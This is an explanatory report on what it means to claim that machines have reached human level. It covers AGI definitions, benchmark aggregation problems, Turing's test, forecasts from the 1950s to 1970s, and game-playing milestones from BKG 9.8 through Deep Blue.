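# Claims that machines have reached human level, and the idea of a threshold in AI progress

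## What it means to say a machine has reached human level

Human-level artificial intelligence is, loosely, a machine that can do what people do as well as they do it. Forecasters, companies and journalists often treat it as a line that a machine either has or has not crossed, and people have claimed for decades that machines have crossed it. In September 2026, for example, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

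METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the usual way, as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Neither term refers to a measurement, but researchers can measure performance on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers often give people the same tasks and use their score as the human baseline. A developer claims human parity when it reports that a system's score equals that baseline or does not differ from it by a statistically significant amount. That claim covers one test, and concluding that the system is AGI takes further argument.

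### Three assumptions

In this report, the threshold model is the view that AI progress passes one identifiable boundary at which machines match humans, and that passing it matters. It assumes that capability fits on a single scale, that humans occupy a definite point on that scale, and that something important happens when a machine gets there. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when few researchers took it seriously, accepts the scale and expects machines to pass humans on it and reach superintelligence. But he doesn't consider the human level significant. Musser quotes him as calling it "an arbitrary point" in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026.

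The single scale has some statistical support. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating benchmarks as the tests. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, that combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in people. The models therefore seemed to differ mainly in how well they did across all the benchmarks.

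The pattern then weakened, with the share on a set of four benchmarks falling from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. He also gives a reason to distrust the high figures, which is that later models beat earlier ones on almost everything, and this raises the correlations regardless of their underlying cause.

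Even if scores on every benchmark rose in step from each model to the next, models could still pass the human baseline in arithmetic decades before they passed it in cooking, because a correlation between models carries no information about where people score. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in a 2026 essay on the term AGI that, because AI is far above people on some tasks and far below them on others, systems can satisfy one definition of AGI long before they satisfy another. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, she writes, the competing definitions might all have been met at roughly the same time.

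The remaining assumption, that something important happens at human level, needs evidence of its own. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that any level of capability brings sudden effects. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which did mark a threshold because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

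### Four choices

Every claim that a machine has reached human level depends on four choices, stated or not: a measure (which tasks, and how to score them), a reference human (the person or group the machine is compared with), a rule for combining many results into one verdict, and a consequence that is supposed to follow. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly criticizes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" for not specifying which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

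A measure of human level includes the test conditions as well as the tasks. The AGI Society reports two scores for the same model, Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Conditions also affect how well people perform, as when an adult uses a calculator for arithmetic.

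*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that AI companies have published. OpenAI writes of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In either definition, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. These readings set very different standards. In chess, human ability ranges from people who barely know the rules to Magnus Carlsen, and a machine can spend years in between, at human level by one reading but not by another.

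People who claim that a machine has reached human level can leave out what would follow from it, although that is usually why anyone cares. Toner advises people who expect a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones need different tests, so claimants would find it much easier to choose a measure if they first decided which consequence they meant.

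### A worked example

The table shows an invented system's scores on five tasks, on a scale where the median adult scores 100 on each. It then gives the scores of an invented expert in each task on the same scale, followed by the system's scores on a scale where the expert scores 100.

| | System (median adult = 100) | Expert (median adult = 100) | System (expert = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1000 | 400 | 250 |
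| Translation | 105 | 210 | 50 |
| Essays | 90 | 180 | 50 |
| An unfamiliar game | 60 | 150 | 40 |
| Folding laundry | 5 | 125 | 4 |
| Mean | 252 | | 79 |
| Median | 90 | | 50 |
| Minimum | 5 | | 4 |
| Tasks at 100 or above | 2 of 5 | | 1 of 5 |

If human level means the median adult's score, set at 100 on each task, the verdict depends on how the task scores are combined. By the mean, the system passed human level long ago and now scores two and a half times as high. By the median, it falls just short, at 90. It also fails a majority rule, since it reaches 100 on only two of the five tasks, and it falls far short of a rule that requires 100 on every task because its laundry score is so low.

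The mean is above the threshold only because of the arithmetic score. Without that task it drops to 65, and with every score capped at 100 it is 71. The arithmetic score of 1000 also depends on what is measured. It could reflect speed, with the system doing ten times as many sums a minute as the adult. If accuracy were scored instead, and the adult were right 95% of the time and the system always right, the arithmetic score would be 105 and the mean would be 73, below the threshold.

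Replacing the median adult with an expert has the same effect. The mean falls from 252 to 79, so the machine no longer reaches human level under the one rule by which it had. The expert column also describes five different people. Few translators are also calculating prodigies, and if the rule requires matching the experts on every task, probably no person would meet it. Using the median adult creates a milder version of this problem. Half of all adults fall below the median on any given task, and if the five skills were unrelated, only about 3% would reach it on all five.

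Real profiles behave in much the same way. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the scores that other researchers had given OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities and combined them by several rules. The ordinary mean was 58%, the geometric mean, which penalises low scores, was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalises them more heavily, was 0%. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. (Even the 16% is generous: Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, without which the geometric mean would be zero as well.)

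People who argue publicly about whether machines have reached human level often use different tasks, comparison groups and standards without saying so. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes an example from November 2026. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and said he had found it together with the company's model Claude. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that there were still no cars that drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and no robots to match an eight-year-old. Musk had treated one spectacular result in mathematics as enough. LeCun chose other tasks, compared machines with teenagers and children instead of mathematicians, and treated failure at ordinary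 tasks as disqualifying. Both could have all their facts right and still disagree. Even the 20-hour figure depends on what counts as training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records one reader's reply that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training.

### Human-like, general and skilled

Arguments about human level often bring in a separate idea, resemblance to people. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, use "human-like" for thinking by processes comparable to those humans use, and "human-level" for thinking as well as humans do. Neither implies the other. A chess program can beat every grandmaster by methods no grandmaster uses, and a program built on a faithful theory of human memory may still perform badly.

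The philosopher Tim Maudlin commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report by the philosophy site Daily Nous on a claim that AGI already exists. He argued that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any task that consists of typed questions and replies, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a strong objection to inferring intelligence from performance alone, but it doesn't affect claims about level, because the table's score would stand even though the table isn't intelligent. Test results can support a claim that a machine has reached human level on a test, but a claim that it thinks requires something more, and there is no agreement on what.

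The other idea is generality, the range of things a system can do, as distinct from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the first large language models were general though barely articulate, so he holds that AGI arrived with them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a proposal to measure the two separately, with generality describing the distribution of tasks an agent can solve and capability describing how far up the range of difficulty it gets on average. Under this proposal, "human level" could mean matching a human's generality, capability, or both, and people who use the phrase seldom specify which.

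Whether humans are themselves general is also in dispute. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. It says Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no actual person has enough of any of these. Their reply seems right about actual people, but Musk and Hassabis are describing an idealised one. If humans are specialists, this is a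 problem for the threshold model, because human ability is then uneven, and a machine with different strengths can be above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

### Whether human level is a property at all

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything formally. He argues that the comparison has no fixed terms, because people vary and nobody has settled the mix of tasks, how to add up abilities, or the resources allowed. He also argues that human competence reflects adaptation to a particular environment, so matching it would not amount to generality. He replaces a plain yes or no with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), in which a system A can count as AGI only relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ of how often each task comes up, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing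 power, memory, data, time and tools.

Whether a system reaches human level on average depends on how the tasks are weighted, which is easy to overlook. The mean of 252 in the worked example gives each task a weight of one fifth, but other weights are possible. If laundry makes up 40% of the work, essays and games 20% each, translation 15% and arithmetic 5%, the same scores average 98, just under human level. Moving one percentage point from laundry to arithmetic raises the average to 108. Majumdar proves a related and more general result, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI.

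He is right that a claim without these terms is incomplete, but a claim that includes them can be informative. "Taller than the average Dutch man" is also relative to a population, yet measurements can establish it as a fact about someone.

Using the word without qualification can also be defended. In a Nature commentary of February 2026, quoted by Daily Nous, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but argue that people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Many useful words work this way. Some men are plainly bald, for example, even though no particular number of hairs separates them from everyone else.

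This answers the charge of meaninglessness, but it does much less for the threshold model, which needs a boundary that somebody can identify. Clear cases at the extremes don't settle how to classify a system in the middle, and Toner places today's best systems there, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'. Even if Chen and his colleagues are right that current systems are generally intelligent, there would still be no day on which that became true.

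## The first tests, forecasts and claims, 1950 to 1973

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for comparing a machine with people. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and exchanges typewritten messages with the other two. The interrogator has to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

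Turing wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?". He argued that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" depend on common usage, the old question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he found absurd. The game also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, because the interrogator can't see, touch or hear the players. Typed questions can still cover almost anything, and in his examples the interrogator asks for a sonnet, the sum of two numbers and a chess move.

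The game supplies a measure (how often interrogators are wrong) and a human baseline (how often they are wrong about the man). But it tests resemblance to people as well as ability. In one of Turing's examples, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and then answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered correctly at once would give itself away. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said that it need trouble nobody if a machine did play well. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it does not.

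Turing forecast that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, or about 6,000 times the figure he gave for the Manchester computer of his day.

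Turing set no pass mark, though people have often treated this forecast as one, on which a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. The 30% is what remains after his 70%, and it describes how well he expected machines to do by a certain date. His question about the game implies another standard, the rate at which interrogators misidentify the man, for which he gave no figure. If they misidentified the man 45% of the time, a machine that fooled 30% would fulfil the forecast and still do worse than the man.

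Turing also did not claim that such a machine would think, since he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He separately predicted that language would change, so that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He offered all of this as conjecture. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, said that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". That would help explain why Turing left so many details open, such as who the interrogators should be. Later organisers of Turing tests had to settle these details themselves.

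### Four predictions for 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He expected them to come true within ten years, whereas Turing had allowed fifty years for his. Simon had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and checked how they stood two years before the deadline.

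The first forecast was that a computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote a chess program, which lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In 1967, Mac Hack VI, a much better program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a provisional American rating of 1493, about 700 points below master level. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

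The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1965 the best-known candidate was a proof, by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote in a review that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. No better candidate had appeared by 1967. When the prediction came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but the program didn't discover the theorem,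 because a person had posed the problem.

The third was that a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, so the prediction depended on the critics' judgment. Simon and Newell didn't specify which critics or how many had to agree, so nobody can say when it was fulfilled. In the 1990s, long after the deadline, some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but they were a concert audience rather than a panel of critics.

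The final prediction was that psychologists would express most of their theories as programs, or at least as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". They had not done so by 1967 and still have not, although computer models became a standard tool for studying thought. The second half of the prediction is loose enough that a sympathetic reader could say much of cognitive psychology fulfils it.

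All four predictions failed by their deadline, and the two about music and psychology are hard to judge at any date. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected at once. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), he considered the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

### Forecasts of a general machine

A chess program can be a champion without being able to do anything else, and the four predictions don't mention human level. Simon's most quoted forecast comes closer to describing it. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to his 1965 book on automation, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not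 do all the work people do by either year.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs. Simon thought machines would take the work in which their advantage over people was greatest, leaving people the work in which it was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground or serving customers face to face. This context softens his forecast about employment more than his forecast about capability, because he wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work, but that "economically" people would still do some of it.

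The boldest forecast of the period appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months, and soon after that its powers would be incalculable. The forecast has all the parts of the threshold model, which are a reference human, a list of tasks and a consequence. The consequence resembles the one I. J. Good had argued for in 1965.

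Minsky denied having said it. According to histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, whose laboratory had built the robot in Darrach's article, complained that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

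On this evidence, nobody should quote the passage as Minsky's words. His real opinion in 1970 is harder to establish. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written in his own book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also wildly optimistic, but it allowed perhaps thirty years instead of eight.

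### Checkers and conversation

Before the forecasts came due, some people thought that machines had already begun to match human experts. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers (draughts) program that searched several moves ahead and learned from the games it played. In 1961 two editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, asked him for an account of the program's best game. Samuel arranged a match against a strong opponent, Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, and in 1962 the program won. IBM's Research News described Nealey as "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players".

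Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the champion checkers program Chinook, investigated Nealey and the game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his account. Nealey first won the state championship in 1966, so he was not a former champion when he played the program in 1962. He didn't play in the national championship, and his tournament results didn't support his claim to be a master. Chinook's analysis shows that the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last piece off his back row and let the program get a king. The program later made a blunder, which Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke, but Nealey missed his chance to draw.

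Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. That left the two level over all seven games, which is reasonable evidence that the program had reached Nealey's standard. But it was much weaker than the best players. In 1966 Samuel took it to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it lost all four games it played against each of them.

People kept repeating the claim after these results. Dreyfus, the field's harshest critic, repeated in 1965 that the program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Bellman, who had called Simon and Newell irresponsible, predicted the same year that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. Many people came to believe that it was already solved. As late as 1992, when Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official why his agency had rejected a proposal for checkers research, the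 man answered, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced in April 2007 that it had solved checkers and that the game is a draw with perfect play on both sides.

Conversation, unlike checkers, has no rules that determine a winner, and impressions of a machine's ability depended heavily on who was talking to it and what they expected. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist who reflects patients' statements back to them. The program searched each sentence for keywords and fitted the rest of the sentence into a stock reply, so a user who typed "I am unhappy" might get a question about how long the unhappiness had lasted. The program had no information about unhappiness or any other subject. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about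 the obvious without seeming ignorant.

Joseph Weizenbaum did not claim that his program ELIZA had reached human level, but he reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that it was not a person. He later wrote that his secretary, who knew he had built the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Reactions like hers disturbed him, and he became a prominent critic of AI. These reports are anecdotes, with no error rate and no comparison with a human. They also involve people who were confiding in the program, whereas Turing's interrogator is trying to tell the machine from a person.

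Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, ran a test closer to Turing's game in 1972. His program PARRY simulated a man with paranoid delusions. It tracked its levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which changed with the interviewer's remarks and affected its replies. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Colby's team then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked them to tell the program from the patient. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

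An error rate of about half is well above the 30% in Turing's forecast, but Colby's test was much easier for the machine than the one Turing proposed. The psychiatrists who had to pick out the program could only read transcripts, so they couldn't ask questions designed to expose it. They were also comparing PARRY with paranoid patients, who may be evasive or hostile, or fix on one subject whatever the interviewer asks, so they could mistake its failures to follow the conversation for symptoms. The test suited Colby's purpose of checking a model of paranoia, but its result is weak evidence that a machine could converse as well as people generally do.

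### Dreyfus and the tree

Researchers tended to count results like Samuel's as first steps toward a general machine. Feigenbaum and Feldman, in the 1963 anthology that carried his best game, placed existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence", with human intelligence further along it as a milestone. They defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and wrote his critique for the RAND Corporation, replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough for him to reach it that way.

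Dreyfus cited as evidence a pattern of early success followed by stagnation, which he saw most clearly in translation. Programmers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time, and over the next ten years five American agencies spent about $16 million trying, and failing, to get from there to good translations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, explained that success had seemed near because researchers had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. If people solve the easy problems first, the share they have solved is a poor measure of how far they still have to go.

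Dreyfus explained the pattern by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. Computers could handle rote association, such as word-for-word translation, and simple formal systems, such as checkers, where a program can search far enough ahead to play well. They could make little progress in complex formal systems, such as chess, where the possible lines of play multiply too fast to search, and none in informal activities, such as the everyday use of language. He argued that a good chess player first notices that part of the board looks promising and only then counts out the moves, and that digital computers could do only the counting. He concluded that the areas of intelligent activity are discontinuous and "that the boundary is near".

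Dreyfus had written that no program could play "even amateur chess", but in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Papert, an MIT colleague of Minsky's who had arranged the game, wrote in a hostile memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that Dreyfus was "very roundly trounced". Simon, whom the Chessprogramming wiki quotes as a spectator, remembered "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur in a later book, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017).

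Dreyfus protested that his sentence was a statement of fact about the programs of 1965, not a prediction. That is true of the sentence, but he had also argued that significant progress in games like chess would need a different kind of computer, and Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital one. Papert asked whether the program counted as significant progress. If Dreyfus said no because it was not a world champion, the limit he set for digital computers might lie above most people's ability, and would not stop them from reaching ordinary human level. If he said yes, his method of locating the limit had failed. Papert also complained that Dreyfus treated chess as something computers either can or cannot play, when some play it "to some degree", and that he never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

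Papert was right about chess, but the tree analogy still holds, because early success on easy tasks doesn't show that the same methods lead to the goal. It applies to pessimists too, since a few years of disappointment don't show that the methods have run out. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading the 1965 critique he decided that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He takes its remarks about "digital computers" to mean computers programmed with the techniques of the time. That reading is hard to apply to a passage Papert quotes from a 1967 article, in which Dreyfus denies that the digital computer itself can behave intelligently and calls it the only all-purpose information processor anyone knew how to design. Today's language models run on digital computers. On Muehlhauser's reading, Dreyfus was right about the programs he examined,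 but his argument sets no limit on other kinds of program.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill similarly concluded, in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, that AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities that Dreyfus had described in chess. Because of it, programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending its support for AI research in all but two universities.

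### How typical the optimism was

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are now the standard examples of early overconfidence, and the press of the time encouraged the mood. Fortune's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many of the original predictions to see how representative they were. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the earliest researchers thought it might take only a couple of decades to build. McCarthy was probably one of the optimists. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

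Other eminent people disagreed at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference where the field took shape. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

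Most early publications on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the surviving forecasts may make the field look more optimistic than it was. The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. Most were far more cautious than Simon had been in 1957. They may have been more optimistic ten years earlier, before Simon's deadline passed and the American government cancelled its funding for machine translation, but nobody had asked them then.

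## Machines that beat champions, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016

Simon had expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967. The first reigning world champion to lose a match to a program was a backgammon player, in 1979. A champion is a much clearer point of comparison than Robert Nealey, whose standing at checkers IBM had exaggerated. But a match is a small sample, and people have to agree on its conditions, so most of these victories led to arguments about what they proved.

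### BKG 9.8 and Luigi Villa

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the backgammon program BKG 9.8, which beat Luigi Villa by 7 points to 1 in Monte Carlo on 15 July 1979. Villa had just won the world title, but it was not at stake in this exhibition match, which was played for $5,000. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called it the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in any recognised intellectual activity.

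He also gave the best reasons for not overstating the result. He analysed the games and found that Villa was "certainly the better player", making the technically correct play almost every time, while the program missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice. In the third game Villa offered to double the stake. The program should have refused and conceded the game, but it accepted, and it won only because Villa's dice forced him to leave pieces exposed.

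The program was even luckier in the last game, as Berliner described in *Computer Backgammon* (1980). Over 12 turns each, it rolled 31 points more than Villa. Based on Berliner's figure for the spread of a single roll, a lead at least that large should occur about 7% of the time. Even with that lead, the program had only about a 20% chance of winning before it rolled a double six and took its last four pieces off the board. Berliner told Villa afterwards that they both knew Villa was really the better player.

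Even leaving the dice aside, a match to seven points is a weak test. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win about a third of such matches against a world-class opponent. An equal would win half, so the program's win was only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate. Berliner rated it an advanced intermediate. Villa also may not have taken the program seriously at first, since it played through a robot that had got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony. Backgammon programs reached the level of the best players in the 1990s, starting with Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself.

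### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Checkers involves much less luck, and Marion Tinsley lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. Schaeffer's program Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 US championship, which earned it the right to challenge for his world title. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for the title. Tinsley, who was bored with his human opponents, resigned it and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship, which Deseret News' *Champion vs machine in checkers* described as a compromise to appease people who thought a computer should not be allowed to compete for the real one.

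Tinsley won the first match, in London in 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws. The first six games of the rematch, in Boston in August 1994, were all draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of his health, and the title passed to Chinook. Doctors found that he had cancer, and he died the following April.

Schaeffer (2019), in *World Checkers Champion*, calls Chinook the first program in any game to win a human world championship, and describes the victory as "bittersweet". Strictly, Chinook won the man-machine title, and only because its opponent fell ill after six draws. Those draws are good evidence that Chinook could match the best player in the world, but they don't show that it was better. Chinook then drew a match with Don Lafferty, probably the next strongest player, and beat him in January 1995 with one win, no losses and 31 draws.

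Since checkers was solved in 2007, a program can play it perfectly and cannot lose to anyone, but nobody can now settle whether the 1994 version would have beaten a healthy Tinsley. The solution also shows how little better than the best human players a program can be. The game is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so even a flawless opponent could have beaten Tinsley only when he made a mistake, and he hardly ever made one.

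### Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov

People expected much more from a victory at chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess machine, still presents chess as "an ideal test of whether a computer could rival" the human brain.

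Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions, but Kasparov took the match 4–2. IBM improved the machine for a second match in New York in May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recall that Newsweek called it "The Brain's Last Stand" and that articles compared the damage a defeat would do to human self-esteem with the effects of Galileo's and Darwin's work. They considered this absurd. They thought beating the champion would be an important milestone, but a small one beside the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

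Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In the second, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material immediately and instead made a quiet bishop move that restricted his pieces. He eventually resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by checking indefinitely. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that he had trusted the machine not to overlook such a draw. He also credited it with "a very human sense of danger" and said that he never recovered his concentration.

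After the third game, Kasparov suggested that a person might have intervened. He asked how a computer could find a bishop move that only the best players in the world would find, and then miss an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three, because its first choice had begun to look worse as it searched further. Its search went deep enough to find the reasons for preferring the bishop move, but stopped just short of the drawing line. Kasparov had missed the draw too. IBM said that its staff had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. But it didn't release the machine's logs until after it had taken Deep Blue out of service. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* describes how this delay did nothing to quiet the suspicions. No evidence of cheating has come out since.

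The next three games were draws, and Kasparov lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known mistake in the opening. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two moves in the wrong order, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew the move invited a strong sacrifice and gambled that the machine would not play it. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

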